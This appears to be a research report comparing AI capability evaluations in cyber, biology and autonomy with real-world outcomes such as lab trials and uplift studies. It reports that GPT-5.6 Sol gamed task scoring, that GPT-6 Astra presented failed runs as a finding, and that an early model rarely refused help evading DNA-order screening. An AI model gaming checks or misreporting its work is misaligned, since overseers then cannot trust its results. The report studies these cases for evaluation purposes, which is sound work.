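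The Zero Energy results seem to conflict with Irregular's task results, in which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol were fairly close. Saturation cannot explain why the two models did almost equally well at evasion. But evasion probably mattered less on Zero Energy than it would on a live network, because the only defences were automated. If AISI added a security team, the gap between the models on Zero Energy might shrink.

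Findings on hardened targets also appear to conflict. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". AISI said its results support OpenAI's Critical rating for the Astra models, and OpenAI allows that rating for a model that can carry out novel attacks on "hardened targets". The two findings are compatible if Irregular's targets were better protected than AISI's. Zero Energy was much better protected than The Last Ones, but it was not fully hardened, because it had one protection off, older patches and a router fault.

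### Conditions to match

Before calling two results contradictory, testers should check the following conditions and either match them or estimate the effect of the difference:

- Both tests used the same version of the model, with safeguards on in both or off in both.
- Each model had a scaffold and tools suited to the test, and no model had a better set-up than its rivals.
- The ranking holds at several budgets, whether testers measure them in tokens, hours or dollars.
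- The models started with the same access and the same hints.
- The targets had similar defences and equally recent patches.
- No model was likely to have seen the solutions.
- Scores were far enough from 0% and 100% to show a difference.
- There were enough runs, and enough separate tasks or networks, to rule out chance.

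## Biology: high test scores and small effects in the laboratory

Biology has no safe equivalent of a cyber range, because a successful test would create the dangerous organism itself. A computer simulation would be safe, but it couldn't measure practical laboratory skill. Testers therefore use stand-ins that each cover part of an operation:

| Stand-in | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
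| Planning on paper | Whether people write better plans with a model | Whether anyone could carry out the plan |
| Harmless laboratory work by novices | Whether people get better physical results with a model | Dangerous materials, obtaining supplies, and usually the links between steps |
| Red-team studies | How much experts think the model would help an attacker | A comparison group and any laboratory work |

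Red-team studies depend most on opinion. Anthropic asked over a dozen experts to probe Claude Mythos Preview and rate its help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, which stands for saving an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave it a 4. Several experts found the model most helpful in the areas they knew least, but one warned that people may miss its errors in those areas.

### Tests of laboratory knowledge

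The best-known task-level test in biology is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which covers practical problems in virology laboratories, such as working out why an experiment failed. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions and left out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 279 questions, 172 of which require images.

Each question comes with 4 to 10 statements, and an answer counts only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experts who set the human baseline had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except AI models and colleagues. They averaged about 22%, even though the questions were in their own specialities.

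All-or-nothing scoring makes the gap between experts and models look larger. If every question had five statements, someone who judged each one correctly 74% of the time would get about 22% of the questions right. A model would need to judge about 91% of the statements correctly to score 61%.

Models overtook the experts in early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 later scored 48.3% and Mythos Preview 57.4%. Epoch AI found that most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk had saturated quickly, with the VCT an exception. But even VCT scores no longer offer reassurance that models know less than experts.

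Comparisons with experts also depend on the test's format. OpenAI's system cards, the documents it publishes about each model's tests and safeguards, include a troubleshooting test called ProtocolQA. On OpenAI's version, which requires the model to write its own answer, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 43.8%, below the expert baseline of 54%. In Anthropic's tests, the older Claude Opus 4 matched or beat the human baseline on the multiple-choice version. *LABBench2* (2026) found a similar effect across a wider range of biology tasks. Accuracy fell by 26% to 46%, depending on the model, when the tasks were more realistic and required written answers.

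The most recent results come from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, published on 2 December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both the VCT and a newer version that is harder to pass with shortcuts, roughly 3 points above GPT-6 Astra. It improved modestly on questions about human pathogens but scored lower on molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge. On a test of evading the safety checks DNA suppliers run on orders, it scored 69.8%, below GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%. SecureBio concluded that the changes were mixed and did not amount to a distinct step up in biological capability. The same model took about a third as long as GPT-6 Astra to solve AISI's hardest cyber range, so rapid progress in hacking did not come with similar progress in biology.

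SecureBio excluded refused questions from its knowledge scores and reported refusals separately, and it considered the result on refusals its most consequential finding. With OpenAI's external filters off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of requests in the DNA screening test, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused every request. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that also refused every request.

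### A randomised trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest trial of its type to test whether this kind of knowledge helps people in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers.

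Everyone first received four hours of training in using AI models. The laboratory had all the necessary equipment, but participants received only the goal of each task and had to find a method and choose materials themselves. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The trial's three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), and producing a harmless virus. The main measure was the share of people who completed all three. In the table, the ratio is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, gives the success rates for each task.

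| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| **All three core tasks** | **6.6% (5 of 76)** | **5.2% (4 of 77)** | **0.79 (0.24 to 2.62)** |

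The AI group did slightly worse on the main measure, but the difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.76). The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly on cell culture, which it completed about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the AI group succeeded at cell culture, compared with 63% of the internet group (p = 0.025). However, Hong and colleagues tested several outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests, so this result is fairly weak evidence.

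The researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the AI group for 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because someone who gets ahead early in a task is likely to stay ahead. A statistical model that accounts for the order of the steps gave a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people progress.

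The trial's results for single tasks and for tasks combined therefore disagree slightly. In the AI group, 14 people succeeded at virus production, compared with 9 in the internet group. But only 4 of those 14 also completed the cloning task, compared with 5 of the 9. With numbers this small, that difference could easily be due to chance (Fisher's test, p = 0.38).

Multiplying the success rates for the separate tasks would have given a poor forecast for both groups. In the internet group, the product is 1.2%, less than a fifth of the share of people who actually completed all three core tasks. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could try to produce the virus, and capable participants probably tended to succeed at several tasks.

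The main measure is closer to a set of path-level tests with a combined pass mark than to a campaign-level test. The researchers supplied the DNA for the virus task, so participants didn't have to use what they had built in the cloning task. Participants also didn't have to combine the separate procedures into one project or obtain equipment and supplies.

### What the null result can rule out

The result was not statistically significant, but the models may still have had an effect. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in completion runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with AI to 6.9 points better, which makes a large benefit unlikely. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, and the results rule out a gap of that size.

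The trial's results do not rule out a doubling of the success rate. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a rise to about 17%. Two more successes in the AI group would have changed the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18. Whether a doubling matters depends on the threshold. When Anthropic assessed Opus 4, it considered the risk acceptable at up to 2.8 times the baseline, although it was scoring written plans rather than laboratory work.

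Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that combined all five tasks and allowed for differences in participants' skill. It estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completion by 1.32 for the core tasks (95% range 0.69 to 2.35) and by 1.42 for a typical task of this kind (0.74 to 2.62). These estimates are above 1, while the raw ratio for the core tasks is below 1, because the model also uses the more favourable results on separate tasks. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is more useful for estimating the size of the effect than for testing whether one exists.

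### Larger effects on a computer and on paper

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect when novices used models from the same period on computer-based tasks. Participants worked through eight sets of biology problems and had up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper's summary reports this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.4.

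On the VCT, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while the experts averaged 22.2%. But only ten people took the written tests, alternating between using AI and not using it, so the result is less general than one might expect from the number of questions.

AI made no clear difference on a long virology design exercise, where novices averaged 53% with it and 58% without. The researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper, so the models could not help by finding it. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, which makes the result harder to interpret. Still, the result suggests that some of the benefit on the other tests came from the models finding information that the internet group missed.

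Anthropic's trials covered planning. For Claude Opus 4, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The average score was 25% with the internet alone, 42% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 63% with Opus 4. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) adds that people using the Claude 4 models made substantially fewer critical errors. Every participant still made at least one error that the graders considered critical.

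Opus 4 therefore raised the average score by a factor of about 2.5, but no group produced a plan free of critical errors. If Anthropic had counted only such plans, every group would have scored zero. Hong and colleagues used that kind of strict measure for their main result, and their AI group looked better on the measures that gave credit for partial progress. At least part of the gap between the studies comes from how they counted success.

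### What else could explain the gap

The need for hands-on skill explains the Hong trial's results on individual tasks poorly, although it is the obvious explanation and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Researchers had expected cell culture to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, but over half of the internet group managed it. It was also the task with the strongest evidence that AI helped. In Anthropic's 2024 laboratory pilot, which had only eight participants, people did surprisingly well on basic procedures with or without AI.

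The models seemed least useful for molecular cloning, where participants needed them to analyse DNA sequences and recommend materials. The models often got both wrong. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner, but its requests were not correct more often. The models' errors were in knowledge and reasoning, which a computer-based test could in principle detect. Yet Opus 4, one of the models in the trial, had matched or beaten the human baseline on multiple-choice questions about cloning. For this task, the test was a poor predictor even of the quality of the models' advice.

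Participants may also have gotten less help from the models than the models could provide. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the best model working alone scored 49% on a molecular biology test, while novices using AI scored 25%. In the Hong trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped a model diagnose problems. People who used the models more were not clearly better at cell culture, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out a substantial benefit. Poor use of the models cannot explain the whole gap between test scores and laboratory results, because Zhang and colleagues' novices had the same problem and still improved a lot.

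The trial could have been too short to show an effect. Participants had about 53 days, and half of the AI group had completed cell culture by day 31, compared with day 45 for the internet group. Many people therefore had little time left for virus production. In a longer trial, the AI group's lead might have resulted in more completed workflows, but the internet group would also have had time to catch up.

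The age of the models explains very little of the difference between these studies, because Hong, Zhang and Anthropic all tested Opus 4. It matters much more in a comparison of the trial with the VCT scores of late 2026.

Researchers could separate the effects of poor hands-on skill and poor advice by having novices write instructions for a harmless procedure, some with AI and some without, and having trained technicians follow them. If the AI-assisted instructions worked much better than the others, the novices' lack of hands-on skill would be the likely obstacle. If they worked no better, the problem would be the AI's advice or the questions the novices asked it. Giving some novices several weeks of practice with the models would help distinguish those two explanations.

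### Do the tests overstate the risk, or is the trial out of date?

The trial supports the view that knowledge tests overstate the risk from novices. Models had already outscored most virologists on the VCT, yet novices who could use them for eight weeks did not become measurably better at completing the core tasks. Predictions of the result were also too high. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, surveyed 77 virologists, biosecurity experts and forecasters with strong track records. Their median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish.

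The virologists' forecasts were furthest off, at 30% without AI and 40% with it. But those figures imply that AI would multiply the success rate by only about 1.3, almost exactly what Hong and colleagues later estimated with a statistical model. The virologists mainly overestimated novices, and may have had a fairly good sense of how much AI would help.

People who worry more about the risk can reply that the trial does not rule out a doubling and that a real attacker would not have to stop after 39 sessions. Well-resourced attackers are also a concern. Anthropic believes that a later model, Mythos 5, could significantly help them if it had no safeguards, and Hong and colleagues did not study them. On the other hand, the trial provided a laboratory and supplies, which a real novice would have to find, so in that respect success was easier than it would be in practice.

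Another objection is that the trial tested models that developers have since replaced several times. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, according to METR, and by December 2026 the models participants started with were at least 18 months old. Such delays are common. In medicine, *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that the typical randomised trial tested a model released 21 months earlier. SecureBio, by contrast, received access to GPT-6.2 Astra and delivered its final report 18 days later, in time for the model's release.

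However, a higher VCT score is weak evidence that the effect in the laboratory has grown. Models had already outscored the experts on this test before the trial began, and the trial still found no clear effect, so there is no strong reason to think a rise from 48% to 61% would change this. Tests closer to laboratory work would be better evidence, and the closest available are Anthropic's newer trials, which were done on paper.

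### Trials with later models

In April 2026, Anthropic reported a trial in which biologists with PhDs had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a difficult virus. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical errors, any of which would guarantee failure. Protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the older Opus 4.5, though Anthropic notes that the Opus 4.5 group could spread its hours over an extra day. Participants using Mythos Preview also did significantly better than those with only the internet, but nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best attempt had two critical errors.

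In a second trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic scenario. The graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed, and judged the results consistent with those from earlier models. The two trials therefore give different impressions of progress, even though both involved planning on paper.

Protocols can improve a good deal while every attempt still fails. If the 18 possible errors were independent and equally likely, the chance of a flawless protocol would be 0.03% at an average of 6.6 errors, 0.7% at 4.3, 12% at 2 and 36% at 1. Complete protocols could therefore appear fairly suddenly after several generations in which nobody produced one. Anthropic stresses that even a perfect protocol would be hard to carry out, so a sudden rise in complete protocols would not necessarily bring a similar rise in laboratory success.

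No research group appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. The forecasters expected little change. After seeing the 2025 results, they predicted that 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They had overestimated novices the first time, so they may have overcorrected.

Luca Righetti, a senior author of the Hong trial, wrote for METR that researchers should run such trials about every six months and use them to check the faster tests run in between. He considers staff a bigger obstacle than money. The trial took four people over a year, but its $1.9 million cost falls between the $0.4 million and $2.9 million he estimates for two leading biology benchmarks. He acknowledges that waiting for the next trial is reasonable only if a developer can tighten safeguards after release, which is not possible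 for an open-weight model.

A repeat would also need a better chance of detecting moderate effects. If 6.6% of the internet group again completed the core tasks, a trial would need about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as Hong and colleagues had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. A smaller trial could make progress through the steps its main measure from the start, since many more people complete individual steps than complete all of them. Researchers would then learn sooner whether newer models help, but they would still have to judge how much that progress matters if few people finish.

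## Autonomy: short tasks and long work

Autonomy is easier to test directly than biology because a model can do real AI research on a rented computer without endangering anyone. But most tests last hours, while research projects last weeks or months.

Developers and institutes want to know whether a model could keep itself running without people, for example by copying itself to new machines and paying for them. They also want to know whether it could carry out AI research by itself, which could speed up the arrival of more dangerous models. Several safety frameworks set thresholds for autonomous AI research.

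AISI's RepliBench (2025) tests the components of self-replication separately: obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that define it), acquiring money and computing power, installing a copy on a new machine, and keeping that copy running. A model could do well on each task and still fail to sustain itself, because it would also have to detect when a payment lapses or a server goes down and work out what to do next.

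For AI research, testers usually pick a few demanding tasks and draw conclusions from them. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks. One was a version of a public competition to speed up the training of a small language model, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. Any conclusion about months of work at a large company depends on how well performance on such tasks carries over to that work.

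### METR's time horizon

METR's best-known measure turns results on tasks of many lengths into a single figure. METR first pays people to do each task, with bonuses for speed or success, as emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* explains. People fail if they give up, submit a wrong answer or run out of time after eight hours. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful people's times, an average that a single very slow person affects less than an ordinary one. Models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to each model's results:

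*Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)*

Here *t* is the time the task takes people, *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The horizon is measured in the time people take, not the time the model spends working, so a model with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in ten minutes.

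The same curve also gives horizons for higher success rates, which can be much shorter. According to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025 but an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. These figures imply a *b* of about 0.8. If the curve held at the extremes, GPT-5 would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks that take people about 30 seconds. A model that has to keep itself running for weeks would need reliability closer to 99% than to 50%.

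METR originally found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months, starting from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the doubling time quoted for the plot was four months by late 2026.

However, doubling the time horizon does not represent the same gain in ability at every point on the scale. The curve is fitted on the assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026) tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rose steadily outside that range. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours,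 although both are tenfold increases.

### Problems at long durations

The measure works best when a model solves some tasks and fails others of similar length. METR updated its suite in January 2026 but acknowledged that even the new version had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do (METR, 2026). Only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Once a model solves nearly all the shorter tasks, its horizon depends on a handful of results.

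The figures had become very uncertain by the time METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Understanding AI noted that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, and METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The human times are also less reliable for long tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* points out that these times are more often estimated, rather than measured, when tasks are long. The eight-hour limit helps explain this, because nobody can record a longer successful time.

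Cheating caused a larger problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which gamed the scoring on some tasks. Metavert gives three results, depending on how METR treated those runs:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | About 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | About 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR did not regard any of the three estimates as robust. The lowest is probably the fairest measure of completed work, since a model that exploits the scoring hasn't shown that it can do the task. But it could be too low if the model would have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Leaving out the runs with cheating could raise the estimate, because a model may be more likely to cheat on tasks it finds hard.

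In November 2026, METR responded to the shortage of hard tasks by adding much longer and more open-ended ones, as reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, said that some abilities were still improving exponentially but that models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So the trend continues where a computer can check the answer, but a horizon of many hours should not be read as covering every kind of work that takes a person that long.

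### Passing tests and doing useful work

In 2025, METR had already found a gap between automatic scores and usable work when it gave 18 tasks from large open-source software projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model's code passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, but none of it was good enough for the projects' maintainers to accept. The passing code often lacked documentation or adequate tests of its own, or fell short of the project's standards. METR estimated that fixing it would take 20 to 30 minutes on average, about a third of the time a developer would need for the whole task. The automatic score overstated how much work the model had finished, though the unfinished work could still have saved time.

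In a trial that year, METR had 16 experienced developers do 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. Test scores at the time would also have led most people to expect a speed-up.

Both results describe models from early 2025 and are now mainly of historical interest. METR also had trouble repeating the trial. METR (2026) reported in February that its second study was probably missing the heaviest users of AI. Developers now expected more from the tools, which affected who took part and which tasks they submitted. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. If developers won't work without AI on the tasks it helps most, the remaining tasks will understate its benefit.

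METR has since tried other methods. In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) asked people separately how much AI increased the speed and the value of their work. The two can differ a lot, since someone who makes ten charts in the time one used to take has not produced ten times the value if readers needed only one.

A METR pilot from 30 November, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), compared two AI models, so it did not need a group without AI. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a program for training a model run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. That is a large gain between two models released in the same year, but it comes from one task. A computer can also time the result, and models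 have improved fastest on that kind of work.

A model can speed up research without finishing whole jobs. Newsroom America mentions another METR study, a heavily redacted one from November, which suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If that is right, the company's researchers are benefiting greatly from models that still fall short on many kinds of work when working on their own.

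### Epoch AI's real-work tasks

Epoch AI measured that shortfall directly by giving models tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. Its researchers graded the results by hand against a rubric listing the requirements an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

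Epoch also publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The index and the hand grades agreed fairly well in October 2026 and then came apart. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, reported the first round, and Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported the second on 17 November:

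| Round | OpenAI model | Anthropic model | Index scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| October | GPT-6 Astra: 65% | Fable 5.1: 65% | Close |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra: 65% | Fable 5.2: 82% | Roughly tied |

The November models therefore look equal on the benchmarks but differ by 17 points on real work. None of the six models in that round met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

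A few tasks that suited Fable 5.2 especially well could account for much of its 17-point lead. The October round had 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If the November round had the same number, the lead would be statistically significant only if its standard deviation across tasks was below about 25 points.

The tie on the index could also hide a difference on narrower benchmarks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits the index by subject for the previous generation. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall because it set a record in mathematics, but Fable led by 167 to 164 in software engineering. Coding and data analysis matter more to Epoch's daily work than advanced mathematics does. If the newer models differ in the same way, an index weighted towards Epoch's work would have favoured Fable 5.2,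 even if it contained only short tasks.

Another benchmark of professional work gives the opposite ranking. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks from fields including chip design, law, finance and AI research. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, despite its weak results in software engineering. Fable 5.2's lead in Epoch's study is therefore not good evidence that it is better at real work in general.

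Familiarity with public tests can cause a similar reversal without any change in the type of work. GDPval is a public benchmark of work tasks from 44 occupations. Mercor, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, compared scores on the public tasks with scores on its own extended set, which it kept private:

| Model | Public tasks | Mercor's private tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |
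| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |

Fable 5 came last of the five on the public tasks and first on the private ones. Mercor's tasks may be harder or suit Fable 5 better, but developers may also have tuned the other models more closely to the public benchmark. Epoch's tasks come from its own files, so such tuning would give a model no advantage there.

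### TasteVal

The models' failures at Epoch seem to contradict a result from the same month. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) introduced a test of how well a model chooses experiments and learns from them. Opus 5.5 did better on it than the human experts.

The benchmark has eight private research tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model more resistant to attack. The tested model acts as the "Researcher" and describes an experiment. A separate "Coder" agent, always Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code, then reports the results. The Researcher then designs the next experiment. Each run can use up to 40 hours on one high-end AI chip and 120 hours in total.

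Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 people with recent experience at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two of them attempted each task with the same Coder and limits, and the best attempt became the baseline. The main measure is the compute multiplier. If the expert needed 40 chip-hours to reach a score and the model needed 20, the multiplier is 2.

Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. It refused one task, but excluding that task for everyone barely changed its result. Fable 5.1 had a multiplier of about 1.7 on the same seven tasks. Its interval includes 1, so it was roughly at expert level. The same model failed all of Epoch's tasks in October.

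TasteVal is best described as a path-level test. It tests much more than a single skill, because the Researcher has to plan over many rounds, track what it has learned and decide when to abandon an idea. But the testers choose the problem, and another agent, the Coder, does the coding. Handing off the coding seems to matter little, since Opus 4.8's multiplier was 0.80 when it did both jobs and 0.84 when it worked through the Coder.

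Choosing the problem may matter more. In TASTE, a benchmark from Anthropic, the task is to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research, and answers are scored against researchers' preferences. People agreed with the benchmark's answers about 77% of the time and Fable 5 about 60%. With 92 pairs, 60% is only just distinguishable from guessing. Agreement with researchers does not prove good judgement, but on this evidence a model could run a project very well and still be poor at deciding which one to pursue.

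TasteVal's own measures also give different rates of progress. The compute multiplier has doubled every 3 months since December 2025, whereas the quality of the final result, relative to the expert's, has doubled every 14.6 months. At those rates, the multiplier would grow sixteenfold in a year, while quality would less than double. Both rates can be right if scores rise slowly late in a run, because an expert then needs many extra hours to match a small improvement in quality. The multiplier is more useful for predicting how fast AI will get more out of a fixed supply of chips, and the final score for predicting how good the finished research will be.

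### Automatic scoring, messiness or length

Task length alone explains little of the gap between TasteVal and Epoch's study. TasteVal runs can last for days. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) reported that in another test, Opus 5.5 had up to 12 hours to improve working scientific programs and beat the experts' solutions on 86 of 100. Fable 5.1, by contrast, failed at designing one graphic for Epoch. It had plenty of examples of the house style but put too much information in the chart.

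Both long tests are scored automatically. Automatic scores help in training, since developers can reward a model for correct answers without anyone reading them. They also help during the work, if the model can see its score and correct itself. In one Epoch task, GPT-6 Astra planned a pilot experiment with too small a token budget, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. On TasteVal, a mistake like that would probably have lowered the next score and prompted a second look.

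Jaffe and Sherburn tested the value of this feedback by hiding the scoring method and the scores on four tasks. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. Neither drop was statistically significant with so few tasks. Even if the effect is real, halving Opus 5.5's multiplier would leave it at about 1.15, still around expert level. The experts never tried the version without scores, so their results might have fallen too. So missing feedback alone seems unlikely to explain the failures at Epoch.

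Messiness covers other difficulties of real work, such as unclear goals, scattered information and unwritten requirements. Models that did TasteVal without scores still had a well-described problem, whereas making Epoch's graphic required a sense of what its readers would find clear. Models also struggle with freelance work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports how often people judged a model's work on a complete freelance project to be at least as good as a paid professional's. Fable 5 reached 15.8%, about double Opus 4.8's 8.3%, while the best agent at the benchmark's release reached 2.5%. Many of these projects involve video, 3D models or audio, so some failures reflect weak media skills rather than messiness. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) argues that such projects are still too well defined and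 self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could take over a whole profession.

Epoch's strict grading adds to the apparent gap. Suppose each Epoch task had ten requirements and a model met each one 82% of the time, independently of the others. It would meet all ten on 14% of tasks, and it would have a 20% chance of completing none of 11 tasks. TasteVal has no such pass mark. It also doesn't penalise a submission for being hard to read or badly explained, either of which could be enough for Epoch to reject it.

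Messiness currently looks like the best explanation and length the weakest, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure. Epoch could separate the causes by changing one condition at a time:

| Change to Epoch's tasks | A large improvement would suggest that models are held back by |
|---|---|
| Show the model the rubric before it starts | Unclear goals |
| Let it submit drafts and see only the total score | Lack of feedback |
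| Divide the task into short pieces, with accurate notes between them | Length |

People should also do the tasks with the same changes, since a rubric or a draft score would help them too. TasteVal could run the opposite check by having researchers grade written reports from the models and the experts without knowing who wrote them. If the researchers preferred the experts' reports even on tasks where Opus 5.5 scored higher, the automatic scoring would be missing something that matters in research.

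## Which results have forecast real cyber uplift

A test score has predictive validity if it forecasts the real outcome it stands for. For cyber tests, that outcome is usually uplift to attackers. A puzzle score can be accurate and repeatable but still have low predictive validity, for instance if a lack of the skill it measures wasn't what limited attackers.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair check of predictive validity has four requirements:

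- **Scores recorded before the attacks.** Otherwise researchers can search dozens of published results for the one that fits what happened.
- **The same models.** The attackers must have used the models that the testers scored, with similar tools and safeguards.
- **A measured outcome.** Examples are the share of targets breached or the time an attack took. A few striking cases are not enough.
- **A comparison with similar attackers who lack the model.** Attacks can rise after a model's release for other reasons.

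None of the studies and reports discussed below meets all four criteria. A trial by RAND, an American research institute, comes closest because it measured outcomes and had a control group. But its targets were simulated, and RAND did not check whether the models' earlier test scores predicted how much they helped. Reports of real attacks describe harm to real victims, but they have no control group.

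### RAND's trial with human participants

AISI commissioned RAND to measure how much AI helps attackers below expert level. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 157 people, run between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The three challenges, which RAND calls CTFs, were each a chain of linked steps, so they were closer to path-level tests than to single puzzles.

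AI made no statistically significant difference to most completion rates. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants.

An 18-point effect would matter if it were real, but the trial was too small to tell whether it was. If half the participants were novices, about 39 novices had AI and 39 did not. With completion rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference would be about 11 points, so only a gain of about 22 points or more would be statistically significant. The biology trial with 153 novices had a similar problem.

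Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people the basic skills or motivation to continue but did not make them better at every step. Safeguards also reduced the benefit. Half of the people with AI met refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up requests. The results are therefore weaker evidence about open-weight models without safeguards.

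### How the trial went out of date

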